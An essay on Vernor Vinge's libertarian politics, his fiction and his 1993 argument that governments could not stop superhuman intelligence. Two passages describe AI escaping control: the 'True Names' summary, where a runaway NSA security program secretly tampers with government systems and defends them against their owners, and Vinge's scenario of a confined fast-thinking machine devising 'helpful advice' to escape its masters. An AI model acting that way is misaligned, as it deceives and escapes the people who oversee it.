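# Vernor Vinge's libertarian politics and his doubt that governments could stop superhuman intelligence

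## What were Vinge's politics, and how did he argue for them in fiction?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He taught at San Diego State University from 1971 and won five Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize. Outside the genre, people know him mainly for popularising the *technological singularity*, his name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In a 1999 interview with Prometheus, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, he said that the future is unknowable once people become much smarter than they are now, or make something that is.

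Vinge was also a libertarian. Libertarianism is the view that individual liberty comes first and that coercion by the state is rarely or never justified. Anarcho-capitalism goes further and replaces the state with private firms that compete to supply law, policing and defence. Vinge was sympathetic to both from about 1980, and in a 1993 essay he argued that no government could block superhuman intelligence. Whether his politics led him to that conclusion depends partly on what he believed about governments, when he came to believe it and how firmly.

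### How he became a libertarian

Vinge gave his fullest account of how he became a libertarian in his speech accepting a libertarian fiction prize, printed in McElroy and Vinge's *Prometheus Award Presentation* (2000). He grew up in a liberal academic family. At five or six, he asked at the dinner table what was moral about making people join a union before they could hold a job, and the adults assured him it would make sense when he was older. By his own account, he was not a libertarian until he was about thirty-six.

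Vinge had been interested in anarchy well before that. In his early story "Conquest by Default", technologically superior aliens arrive on Earth, turn out to be anarchists, and treat humanity much as European invaders treated the peoples they overran. Vinge remembered the story as appearing in 1967, but Author Wars' *Conquest by Default*, a bibliographic page, and Biblio's *Analog Science Fiction / Science Fact, May 1968*, a bookseller's listing, both place it in that May 1968 issue. He wanted a culture that would offend a tolerant twentieth-century liberal without being a dictatorship, so he chose anarchy. That left him with what he called the stability problem, which is how a society without a state keeps its strongest group from becoming one.

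His aliens had umpires, whose authority was something like a religion, and a custom that everybody else broke up any group that grew too powerful. "That was magic," he told Prometheus, adding that he had found the mechanism implausible even at the time. So at twenty-three he already saw the main objection to his later politics but had no answer he believed.

In 1980 Sara Baase, a friend and fellow professor in his mathematics department, lent Vinge *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of anarcho-capitalism by the economist David Friedman. Vinge recalled spending two or three weeks recasting every social issue in its terms, though in the 1999 interview he had described about six months of preoccupation. The book converted him, which worried him a little because, he said, an idea that explains everything is often a bad sign. Once his excitement had mellowed, he spent some of his time looking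 for situations that seemed to contradict Friedman's ideas.

He also insisted that his sense of right and wrong had hardly changed since he was five. Taken at face value, this means that Friedman changed Vinge's mind about what could work but not about what was just. Vinge was in his fifties and speaking to a room of libertarians, so his account of his opinions at five is not very reliable. He did, however, consistently credit Friedman's book. He thanked Friedman for it in Vinge (1987), *Vernor Vinge's Acceptance Speech*, and Prometheus' *Vernor Vinge receives Lifetime Achievement Award* (2014) records him naming it again as the key inspiration for his more explicitly libertarian fiction.

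### Friedman's model

Friedman defines a government as "an agency of legitimized coercion". Most people accept it as normal when a government's agents take money or conscript labour, though they would call the same acts robbery or kidnapping if a private party committed them. Friedman says anarchists want police, courts and defence as much as anyone does, but object to the government supplying them.

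He starts with the easiest case, a contract between two firms, who can name an arbitrator in advance. The arbitrator has no police force, and historically did not need one, because a firm that ignored a ruling would struggle to find anyone to sign its next contract. He turns next to protection, which people already buy in the form of locks, alarms and guards. Without a state, private agencies would sell the whole service, and perhaps insure their clients against losses the agencies failed to prevent.

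A problem arises when clients of two different agencies have a dispute. Friedman comes home to find his television gone. His agency, Tannahelp, checks the camera it has installed in his living room and finds a picture of Joe Bock carrying the set out the door. Joe denies everything. Tannahelp says it will send six large employees the next morning to collect the set, and Joe answers that he has his own agency, Dawn Defense, whose contract obliges it to protect him from such a visit.

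A small war looks likely at this point, but Friedman argues that it would be bad business. If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn sends eight, people get hurt, and both firms have to pay higher wages for dangerous work and raise their rates. A third firm that has stayed out of the fight then undercuts them and takes their customers. So the two agencies go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp pays him and Dawn an indemnity, and if the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn lets Tannahelp collect the television. Each pair of established agencies would agree in advance on the court that would hear disputes between their clients.

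The argument rests on how easily customers can leave. A government at war can tax and conscript people who have nowhere else to go. Friedman imagines a world in which everyone lives in a house trailer and moving abroad costs nothing. If the president of France announced a war tax there, the whole population would be gone the next day. He argues that people who buy protection from a firm have the same freedom to leave, without having to move.

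Agencies bargain over the law. Suppose one agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year to have disputes heard in a court that uses the death penalty, and another's would pay $40,000 a year for a court that does not. The second agency pays the first $30,000 to accept its court. It then raises its own rates by $35,000 and keeps $5,000, while the first cuts its rates by $25,000 and also keeps $5,000. Everyone is better off by their own standards, and willingness to pay has determined the law instead of votes. Friedman admits that the result need not be libertarian. If nearly everyone hates heroin enough, agencies will sell laws against it. He therefore uses "anarcho-capitalist" for the institutions and "libertarian" for the free society he hopes they would produce. One objection is that the poor have less to bid with. Friedman replies that they already do far worse on the things governments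 provide, such as schools and policing, than on food and clothes.

Friedman considers two threats to this system. He thinks a protection agency for criminals would lose, because stolen goods are worth more to their owners than to thieves, so the owners would outspend them. He takes much more seriously the danger that the agencies might join forces and become a government. He concedes that such a conspiracy might be practical if only two or three agencies covered the whole United States. If there were 10,000, the customers of any group that began to act like a government could hire another agency to protect them from it. He guesses that the number would be closer to 10,000 than to 3, because a force protecting a million people already seems to him far above the efficient size.

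The argument depends heavily on that guess. The agreements that let thousands of agencies settle their disputes would also give them a permanent way to act together, and a firm shut out of those agreements would have little to sell. Friedman claims only "guarded optimism", and only for institutions that most people over a large area already accept. His safeguard is fairly close to the one in "Conquest by Default", where everyone else gangs up on whoever grows too strong. Friedman improves on it by having them act to protect their own money and safety, whereas Vinge needed a religion to motivate them.

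### What Vinge would and would not claim

Vinge was more cautious than his enthusiasm for the book suggests. He thought anarcho-capitalism was much more workable in a peaceful place, with high technology and enough wealth that people are not "at the edge of death every day", and less plausible amid chaos or violence. This is a significant concession, because people who doubt that a society can do without police are usually thinking of violent and desperate conditions. A system that needs peace to work also needs some way to establish it.

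Vinge thought a steady-state utopia might be hard to sustain if computer hardware stopped improving and people were stuck on one planet, but that a tyranny would be hard to sustain too. He still thought a scheme as libertarian as possible was the best bet for a pleasant and stable future. In the early 1980s, he had been amazed by how much libertarians agreed with each other. By 2000 he had found "enormous gradations of opinion" and some very fierce arguments among them, and he expected many people he would happily call libertarians to disagree with him.

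When people told Vinge that his libertarian ideas were unworkable, his favourite comparison was to explaining democracy to a well-meaning Norman lord in the year 1000. The lord would listen and then explain that it was absurd, because the voters would kill him and another man would be sitting on the hill the next day. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting one's sense of what is possible, but it doesn't help distinguish ideas that could work, as democracy did, from the many that people rightly called unworkable.

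These views don't place him neatly on the political right either. The Hugo Book Club Blog (2024) noted in its obituary that he criticised apartheid in South Africa when many looked away, and that he was never as reactionary as some right-wing fans wished. The blog had first written "libertarian" instead of "reactionary", and changed it after a co-founder of the Libertarian Futurist Society objected. Vinge's own statements repeatedly express confidence in what people do without being ordered to. Reason's *Inside Vernor Vinge's FBI File* (2025) quotes him telling the magazine in 2007 that people are more resourceful, "and even coordinated", than any government.

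### *The Peace War* and its ending

Vinge said he avoided arguing politics in person because he was so bad at it. He argued in stories instead, and his first large attempt was the novel *The Peace War* (1984). In it, the Peace Authority rules the world through its monopoly on a generator that seals its targets inside impenetrable spheres called "bobbles". The Authority suppresses advanced technology so that no rival can build the same weapon. The novel shows the stability problem after the worst has happened, when one group has grown too strong and holds power by keeping everyone else weak.

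William Stoddard, the president of the Libertarian Futurist Society, points out in *Advanced technology, global politics, monopoly power and a struggle for liberty* that the novel includes an alternative to the Authority, a market-oriented, anarchistic society in central California, but that Vinge never portrays it in detail. After the Authority falls at the end, Allison Parker, one of the people chiefly responsible, hopes to restore a government like that of the twentieth-century United States. Libertarian readers who had enjoyed the book until then felt cheated by this ending.

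Vinge answered them in a letter, Vinge (1987), *Vinge explains The Peace War ending*. He wrote that Parker is decent and intelligent, but that for her only a few weeks have passed since she was a US Air Force officer, because time stops inside a bobble and she was in one for decades. She has spent her time in the future in hiding, out of contact with the societies she is judging. In his account, she thinks like a twentieth-century liberal, to whom anarcho-capitalism looks as unstable as democracy would have looked to a thirteenth-century Norman. He had meant to set out the full case against anarcho-capitalism "and then step on" it, but the rebuttal appeared in a separate story, and he apologised for making readers wait for it.

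The publication dates support Vinge's explanation of the unpopular ending, though he gave it three years later, which invites some suspicion. "The Ungoverned", the story he pointed to, came out in 1985, two years before the letter, and deals with the same conflict that Parker predicts.

### "The Ungoverned" as a test of the model

Some decades after the Authority's fall, the Republic of New Mexico, one of several states in the former United States, invades the stateless lands around Kansas. Its leaders assume that a place without a government will be easy to take. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society (2004), they meet a population of clients served by many private defence agencies with intertwined contracts, and some farmers with their own weapons.

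The hero, Wil Brierson, works for one of the companies, and its finances shape much of what he does. In the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society* (2021), the critic Michael Grossberg describes an insurance agent trying to talk to the invaders and undermine the invasion while limiting property damage, because his firm may have to pay for every wrecked building. Friedman's television dispute follows the same logic on a smaller scale. The side with the guns also pays the costs of fighting, so it looks for the cheapest way out.

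Vinge told Prometheus that a working anarcho-capitalist society would be "quite sedate", more peaceful than the present. That makes it a difficult setting for an adventure story, so he used a nation-state to supply the violence. This also led him to the weakest part of the theory, national defence, which Friedman covers in a chapter subtitled "The Hard Problem".

Defence against a foreign army is a *public good*: it protects everyone in the area whether or not they pay, so each person has a reason to let others pay for it. Friedman thinks fighting an invader village by village is a fantasy. He argues that a serious invader would threaten each community in turn with a nuclear weapon, and that after one demonstration the rest would quickly surrender. He suggests ways to fund a common defence voluntarily, including charity, endowed local associations and something like tipping. He thinks it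 would help that defence is worth perhaps ten times its cost, but he does not claim that these methods would be enough. If they failed, he would keep a government for defence alone, while still regarding it as a criminal organisation.

Vinge's story seems to change the assumptions behind the problem in that chapter more than it solves the problem. TV Tropes' *The Ungoverned*, a fan-written guide, describes Jake Schwartz, a farmer who has spent three years stockpiling military hardware, including nuclear weapons. One of the defenders now holds the threat that was supposed to make small communities helpless. Friedman had said that small groups could not defend themselves "pending major technological change", and Vinge supplies that change. He also avoids the problem of who pays for defence, because Schwartz buys his arsenal out of private obsession. A region cannot count on having such a neighbour,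 or on the neighbour's good judgement. According to the guide, the nuclear weapons are illegal even in the ungoverned lands, so part of the deterrent depends on a man breaking his own society's rules.

The choice of enemy also helps Vinge's argument. New Mexico is a regional power whose commanders badly misread the people they are invading, whereas Friedman was worried about the Soviet Union.

Friedman has given the best case for taking a story like this seriously, in a speech printed in the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Celebrating the 45th Prometheus Awards* (2025). He once thought he could prove that every society needs a legal framework supplied by a government. Then he read Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, whose lunar colonists produce their own law, and he could find no contradiction in it. Even a fictional counterexample refutes a theorem if it is consistent.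 The novel helped to convert Friedman, and his own model grew out of that. He later converted Vinge, who used the model in his fiction.

By this standard, "The Ungoverned" does show that a stateless society need not, as a matter of logic, fall to the first army that crosses its border. It also describes in some detail how a firm's interest in low costs could restrain its use of force. It cannot show that such a society would probably survive, because Vinge chose the weapons, the invader and the invader's mistakes. He seems to have known this, since he called the story "maybe too polemical", though he said he had fun with it.

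Friedman took something else from the story. He said it showed him what living in his society might feel like and how differently its inhabitants might see the world, which would not have occurred to him as an economist. He mentioned a less comfortable lesson from another novel, *Oath of Fealty* by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, that when a private organisation takes over the core functions of government, its customers may come to feel about it as citizens feel about their country. If so, they will not switch protectors when rates rise, and the threat of switching keeps Friedman's agencies peaceful.

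### The Prometheus Awards

Libertarian readers rewarded Vinge repeatedly, though not at first. The novelist L. Neil Smith created the Prometheus Award for libertarian science fiction in 1979, and the Libertarian Futurist Society revived it in 1982, adding a Hall of Fame for older works the next year. *The Peace War* was a finalist for best novel in 1985, but the voters chose to give no prize. Its sequel, *Marooned in Realtime*, won in 1987. Stoddard observes that libertarianism is more prominent in the sequel, whose characters look back on a past in which libertarian values triumphed and admire Brierson for helping to bring down one of the last states on Earth.

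| Award year | Work (first published) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Best Novel |
| 2000 | *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) | Best Novel |
| 2004 | "The Ungoverned" (1985) | Hall of Fame |
| 2007 | "True Names" (1981) | Hall of Fame, shared with Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here* |
| 2014 | – | Lifetime achievement |

"The Ungoverned" was inducted in 2004, though the Libertarian Futurist Society's page with Friedman's 2025 speech mistakenly gives the year as 1994. The Society's *Prometheus Awards* winners list has Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We* for 1994 and Vinge's story for 2004, and the Society issued a press release about the win in 2004. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Prometheus Awards Winners By Name* also gives 2004, and it agrees with the Society's list on the other four awards.

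## What did he fear governments would do with computers?

Vinge wrote about governments' use of computers for about thirty years, and the danger he described changed. In his 1981 fiction, a state uses computers to find out who people are and then threatens them. By 2006 he imagined a state with a place inside every chip, and he gave its defenders a serious argument.

### "True Names"

In Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world, where they appear as witches and warlocks. They hide their legal identities, or true names, from one another and above all from the government, which they call the Great Enemy. At the start, agents from the Department of Welfare come to Roger Pollack's home and tell him they know he is the hacker Mr. Slippery. After failing for three months to identify any leading hacker, they had begun watching artists and novelists, guessing that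 some would have a talent for hacking. Among them was Pollack, who writes very good interactive novels.

The agents can coerce Pollack without putting him in prison, because 98 per cent of jobs in this future involve a computer terminal and the government can take away a person's licence to use one. He therefore agrees to spy on his friends.

The agents want his help against a hacker known as the Mailman. For thirty years the government has relied on automated central planning, in which programs allocate resources, suggest laws and outline military strategy. Somebody has been changing those programs. Investigators noticed only because a few offices in the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. About thirty per cent of the programs they could check showed tampering. The agents believe that the armed forces escaped because they run separate systems, but the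 Mailman's code later turns up deep inside the military network. The government had put so many decisions into connected programs that an intruder could take over much of its work without anyone noticing.

Pollack and his ally Erythrina fight the Mailman's forces and end up controlling all the connected computing power on and around Earth. They could rule the world, but Erythrina works out that they would have to destroy at least four major cities and create a secret police to do it, and says they would "end up being worse than the human-based government". So they hand the power back. The government keeps both of them under supervision and sets Pollack to work repairing its welfare records.

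Erythrina later discovers that the Mailman was a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate computer security with software that would grow more powerful regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. The managers cancelled the project, but somebody probably left a copy behind. The copy continued to protect the system from everyone, including its owners.

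Prometheus Blog's *RIP Vernor Vinge* (2024) calls the US government the story's central adversary. That description fits the opening better than the rest, because the government is also the Mailman's main victim and the heroes save its bureaucracy from collapse. Pollack isn't sure whether they have saved America or betrayed it.

Their refusal of power is also less complete than it seems. Erythrina is a frail old woman named Debby Charteris, who is gradually copying herself into the Mailman's core program to outlive her body. Pollack could still stop her, but he decides to trust her. He reflects that every race must pass through a time when its future depends on "the goodwill of one or two persons". He takes comfort in expecting that processors will keep getting faster and that everyone will someday have the power that now takes a planet's resources. Vinge presented this ending as hopeful,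 but in his later work the spread of such power is the main danger.

The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, connects the story to a dispute of the late 1970s, when the US government wanted to restrict strong encryption and many computer scientists wanted the public to have it. In the story, Pollack distrusts the government's standard encryption and uses methods that have leaked out of universities. Some readers took the story as a plan. Tim May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, read it in 1986. Two years later, partly under its influence, he wrote "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". He later helped lead the Cypherpunks, a mailing list whose members developed tools for anonymous communication.

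Reason's *FBI Spied on Libertarian Sci-Fi Author Vernor Vinge In 'Espionage' Case* reports that the FBI looked into Vinge in 1982 because he had held a security clearance and might have been in contact with Karl Amatneek, an engineer under investigation for espionage. By January 1983 the bureau had not established a link between the two men, and it did not release the file until 2025.

### A piece of every processor

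Vinge was less confident than May that computers would free people from the state. In 1996 he gave a talk at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference on *ubiquitous law enforcement*, his term for a state's use of networked devices to watch people and enforce its rules everywhere.

He raised a similar worry in November 1998 at a conference held by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to a news report that Bolcer (1999) reposted in *Stay Away*, Vinge said people distrusted computers when only governments could own the multimillion-dollar machines, because they could not control them. He credited the personal computer with easing that fear by making its owners feel that technology increased their freedom. He warned that a government might come to look less invasive while owning a piece of every processor. It could collect taxes through people's own computers and leave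 them less room to dissent.

### Focus and *A Deepness in the Sky*

In 1999 Vinge published *A Deepness in the Sky*, a novel about a tyranny that does not need better software. It takes place about 8,000 years from now, in a part of the galaxy where nobody has managed to build true artificial intelligence. Two human fleets arrive at a star whose single planet is home to intelligent spiders. One fleet belongs to the Qeng Ho, a culture of traders, and the other to the Emergents, who rule three planets. After a short war, the survivors of both fleets are stranded there under Emergent control.

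The Emergents' great advantage is Focus. Jo Walton (2011), in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, explains that they use a virus to alter people's brains so that the victims care about nothing except their speciality. The Emergents can direct a Focused person towards piloting, automation or translation, and the victim will keep working. One of them, Trixia Bonsol, translates the spiders' language. When Ezr Vinh, the young Qeng Ho trader who loves her, tells her that she is a human being and not a machine, she keeps tapping at her keys.

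Focus solves an old problem for tyrants, who need translators, engineers and analysts capable of independent judgement but risk having such people turn against them. Software would be more obedient, but in this setting it can't do the work. Focused specialists have human skills, obey like programs, and don't need to be paid or persuaded. Vinge later said that ubiquitous law enforcement would require spectacular improvements in software. The Emergents manage without those improvements by using Focused people to do what their software can't.

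Walton recalls that many readers said online they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She thinks it would still become a tool of repression, because employers would start hiring only people who "volunteered". This outcome is awkward for a libertarian, since no government would have to force anyone.

The Qeng Ho are traders who broadcast technical information and standards to help fallen civilisations recover, because recovered civilisations make better customers. Pham Nuwen, the legendary figure who shaped their culture, has seen how often civilisations collapse and dreams of an interstellar empire that would last. But any ruler would struggle to hold one together because ships travel slower than light.

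Pham is travelling with the fleet under an assumed name, so he sees Focus up close. The Kara.Reviews review of *A Deepness in the Sky* says Focus tempts him almost irresistibly because it could make his empire possible, and credits Ezr's idealism with keeping him from doing wrong. He eventually gives up the plan because, according to *A Finite Future* (2011), he finds the sacrifice too great. His empire would depend on slaves who could no longer even want to be free. Pollack and Erythrina had turned down power for a similar reason, but Pham has more to lose by refusing, since he hoped to end a cycle of disasters.

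Vinge told Prometheus that the novel had libertarian content, some of it dystopian. He pointed to a speech of about a page in which Trud Silipan, an Emergent, says that people who buy and sell are the lowest form of life. Vinge called Silipan's society the opposite of everything libertarian and placed the Qeng Ho in the libertarian tradition. He also found something libertarian in the spiders' monarchy, whose king can barely raise taxes for a war without winning a plebiscite by a wide margin.

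He admitted in the same interview that free societies in the book collapse too. One is well educated, with thousands of years of history to learn from and hundreds of millions of people who understand why free trade works. No invasion or natural disaster strikes it. Its people keep making their economy more efficient, with practices such as just-in-time inventories, until it has so little slack that a small breakdown can spread. Special interest groups also use their freedom to win special rules for themselves, which slowly makes the society more rigid.

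Pham arrives with outside help and perhaps saves a few billion lives. Vinge pointed out that a perfect rescue would only have put the society back on course for the same disaster, which he called "a very discouraging conclusion". He said he didn't know whether it was true and that the collapse was partly a plot device. Still, he had given his own side's best society a fatal weakness that a good understanding of economics could not fix.

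The novelist Wil McCarthy, himself a Prometheus winner, calls the novel "an apolitical book about spiders" in Prometheus Blog's *The Prometheus interview with Wil McCarthy, part 2*. Vinge's own account makes it hard to believe he intended an apolitical book, but readers who find politics in it disagree about its target. In the comments under Walton's essay, Henry Farrell complains of preachy libertarianism and of hints that redistributive liberalism leads to the Emergents. Other commenters see the Emergents as fascists or modern managers. The Emergents talk about the collective good while a few of them live off everyone else's work, which fits several kinds of regime. The novel is a stronger argument against controlling people's minds than against any particular economic policy.

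### Control without a conspiracy

In his notes for a 2005 talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge returned to ubiquitous law enforcement as one of four possible futures (Vinge, 2005). The other three were catastrophic computer failure, an end to hardware improvements, as in *A Deepness in the Sky*, and the technological singularity. He thought ubiquitous law enforcement needed only a few more years of better hardware and "spectacular (and malignant) improvements in software", and that there was nothing mysterious about it. He added, with a smiley, that he was using it in his next novel to make it plausible that the secret police could beat the hackers.

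He described the hardware at the 2006 Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, in a talk that Wendy Grossman covered for the Guardian and Boing Boing excerpted. His *Secure Hardware Environment* reserves a small part of every chip, and some bandwidth, for regulators. Manufacturers build the standard into new chips and the old machines become obsolete, so nobody has to confiscate them.

Vinge jokingly called this trend "the great conspiracy against human freedom", but his explanation doesn't require anyone to conspire. He borrowed the novelist Doris Lessing's observation that barons on opposite sides of a river don't need to be in league if their interests coincide. A film studio might want chips that refuse to play pirated films, a tax office might want a record of sales, and the police might want to trace messages. The same reserved part of the chip could serve them all, so each has a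 reason to support it without wanting a surveillance state or having to defend the complete system. Vinge also blamed programmers, who may forget the consequences if the technology is interesting enough.

Such a system could plausibly grow this way, but the interests behind it might not coincide for long. A bank or an army that wants secure machines has good reason to oppose a part of the chip that somebody else controls. The scheme would also give attackers a single target, because anyone who captured the regulators' part could reach every device. Vinge had already warned in his 2005 notes that relying everywhere on identical semiconductor parts could create a single point of failure. In "True Names", the few paper records that offices had kept off the network exposed the Mailman's tampering.

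### The case for central control

*Rainbows End* (2006), the novel that grew out of these ideas, is set in 2025. Three superpowers, China, the United States and an Indo-European Alliance, are rivals, but all fear new weapons. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, this is because technology has made it possible to kill great numbers of people very quickly, and only constant work by the intelligence services, together with the Secure Hardware Environment, prevents a catastrophe. The US Department of Homeland Security makes the hardware compulsory.

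These governments have also learned from the market. Stoddard (2006), in his review of *Rainbows End*, finds them in some ways more powerful and intrusive than ever, yet content to work through markets and decentralised networks of analysts. One character dismisses government crash programmes as "twentieth-century foolishness" and says it is better to fool the market into cooperating. The state in "True Names" was vulnerable because it planned centrally. The governments in *Rainbows End* are harder to resist because they turn the distributed cooperation that libertarians admire to their own ends. In *The Peace War*, by contrast, the Authority held power by suppressing technology.

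Vinge (2010) stated the general argument for control most directly in the notes for a talk, "Power to the people!", where he divided people into Makers and Breakers. Technology can do enormous good, he wrote, but it almost always gives more power to people who want to do harm as well. These Breakers may be few, but it is always easier to break things than to make them, and some people enjoy destroying good work simply because they can.

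The argument gets stronger as weapons get cheaper. If one person in ten million would use a weapon that could destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them. Punishing an attacker doesn't bring the city back, so somebody has to find the attackers before they act. Nobody knows in advance who they are, which becomes a reason to watch everyone. A regulator inside every chip would be a cheap way to do that. Objecting that such a system would be tyrannical is not enough, because its defenders can reply that the alternative is mass death.

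### "Power to the people!"

In 2010, Vinge's reply was what he called *broad populism*, meaning networked cooperation among tens of millions to billions of people from every part of humanity. He thought most people were good-hearted and mainly interested in "cultivating their own gardens". Through networks, they could see how their interests connect with much larger problems, and get an immediate reward for helping, such as an answer to a question or a solution to a problem. Networks could also bring together people from hostile groups. He suggested that this kind of cooperation might be the only thing with both a wide enough view and enough attention to detail to give the Makers an edge.

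His main evidence was Wikipedia. He wrote that ten years earlier he would probably have expected vandals to cripple anything like it, and that its success so far was remarkable. He had already dedicated *Rainbows End* to Wikipedia, Google, eBay and similar tools (*Vinge's Singular Vision*, MIT Technology Review, 2006).

Wikipedia is good evidence that large numbers of volunteers can keep up with vandals, but poor evidence about weapons. An editor can restore a vandalised article in seconds from a saved copy, so the defenders can fail often without lasting harm. Nobody can bring back people killed by an engineered disease, so an attacker may need to succeed only once. Vinge gave no example of open cooperation stopping an attack of that kind. He asked in the notes whether his hopes were wishful thinking, and he called Wikipedia a story still in progress.

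He also listed many ways the same networks could help the Breakers. Gangs, vigilantes and al-Qaeda could use them, and software could organise a secret society in which no member knew the true names of more than two or three others. He was especially worried about nationalist populism in a large country, perhaps behind network barriers put up by its government. Such a mass movement could be worse than the government that encouraged it.

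Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* contains a better argument for dispersing power than his notes do. A group of intelligence officers investigates a mind-control weapon, and the most senior of them is secretly behind it. He believes he may have to enslave humanity to save it. If a few officials guard everyone else, one of them can become the threat and use the whole system to hide it. Independent watchers would have a better chance of catching him, though Vinge never showed that they could find a hidden laboratory in time.

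## Why did he think governments could not stop superhuman intelligence, and did his politics lead him there?

Vinge thought a state might one day watch almost everyone through their own machines, but he did not think even such a state could prevent superhuman intelligence. He made this argument in a few sentences of an essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

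### The 1993 argument

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A government that wanted to prevent all four would have to restrict several kinds of research, including ordinary work on networks and interfaces. That work was already under way, mostly among people who did not think of it as a route to superhuman intelligence.

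Vinge allowed that the singularity might be impossible. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants guessed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and thought the singularity might never come. His claim about governments therefore depends on the singularity being possible: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will."

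The argument for that claim has three steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage over rivals, which may be economic, military or even artistic.
2. If one party gives up an advance, a rival will take it for the sake of that advantage.
3. A law or custom against an advance therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument is stronger because it applies to every advance, not only the last one. People could create a superhuman mind without ever deciding to, just by continuing to choose slightly better tools, such as the design software and symbolic mathematics programs Vinge saw in 1993. A ban on the final step would come late, and a ban on the earlier steps would deprive everyone of useful tools.

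Vinge then made a bolder claim, that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". His three steps explain why one country would be foolish to stop alone, but not why governments that all wanted to stop could not make and enforce an agreement. Perhaps each would suspect the others of cheating, or private laboratories would carry on in secret, but he does not spell this out. He mentions only that fiction has imagined laws to stop such progress, citing Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly changed version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, left out even the mention of laws and customs.

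Vinge also used the argument from competition against the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or bind them with strict rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This argument applies as much to a careful company as to a government.

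### What governments could still do

A state that can't prevent something may still be able to turn it to bad ends. Vinge made this distinction in *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview Reason published in 2007. Mike Godwin interviewed him in the weeks after his 2006 talk about regulators inside every chip, and asked whether such pervasive control might stall the singularity. Vinge answered that, apart from blowing up the world, governments would have "a very hard time blocking the Singularity". This is a little weaker than his flat "it will" in 1993, though he repeated those words too.

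He found it "somewhat more plausible" that governments would pervert superhuman intelligence. He didn't define this, but he tried to recall a story with the newspaper headline "Today Parliament Met and Abolished the People". He also pointed to the tyranny in *A Deepness in the Sky*, which arises without any singularity. The 1993 essay has a similar dark joke, borrowed from Drexler, that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens. He seems to have worried that rulers would benefit from the new machines and stop depending on the people they rule.

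Vinge went on to suggest that these abuses might turn out to be irrelevant, in a passage that later readers have mostly seen in excerpts. Every country, he said, has an interest in providing "the illusion of freedom" for the millions of people who must be happy and creative for the economy to work. In his view, those people are more diverse, resourceful and even coordinated than any government. Free markets already give them that power, and computer networks increase it enormously. He thought the illusion might eventually have to be "more like the real thing than any society has ever achieved" and satisfy a new kind of populism that was well informed, tolerant and watchful.

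In its September 2025 article about Vinge's FBI file, Reason began the quotation just after the words about an illusion. The print version that December cut more and began with "People are more diverse". Both versions leave a simple tribute to free people and free markets. Vinge described something closer to a bargain, in which rulers who would be content with a pretence of freedom have to provide more and more real freedom because they need what free people produce.

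The bargain lasts only as long as rulers need those people. In 1993 Vinge had expected machines to take over increasingly skilled jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. If he was right, most people would lose their bargaining power as superhuman intelligence came closer, which is when they would need it most. He did not reconcile the two predictions in the interview.

Vinge also thought people could influence how the singularity begins. Just after calling it inevitable in his 1993 essay, he wrote, "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He said people were free to set the initial conditions in ways that made the outcome less hostile, although it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. His argument does not rule out governments helping to set those conditions.

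### Steering instead of banning

He favoured nudging development towards *intelligence amplification*, raising human intelligence through computers, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was probably easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human brain. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

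He suggested admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments, and developing decision-support software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it. He also proposed using local networks to make groups of people more effective than their individual members. He thought the Internet was the fastest-moving project of all, and he took the "very anarchy" of its growth as evidence of its potential. He meant his group software for working teams, and warned that in a political meeting it "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

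Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he admitted he could not show that it was. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

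By September 2005, when he spoke at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge had a clearer idea of what he wanted to avoid, which was a *hard takeoff*. In a *soft takeoff*, the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, while a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning (Vinge 2005). He found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one, which he compared to a natural disaster. A hard takeoff might follow from an innocent experiment or a marketing coup, or it might be "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

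In the same notes he said there were very good arguments that banning forms of research is futile, and he recommended amplification as a way of trying for a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on it. It might let them keep up as events accelerated, so that people could think about the transition and have some control over it, even if it came no later. Very large numbers of people could take part through the Internet.

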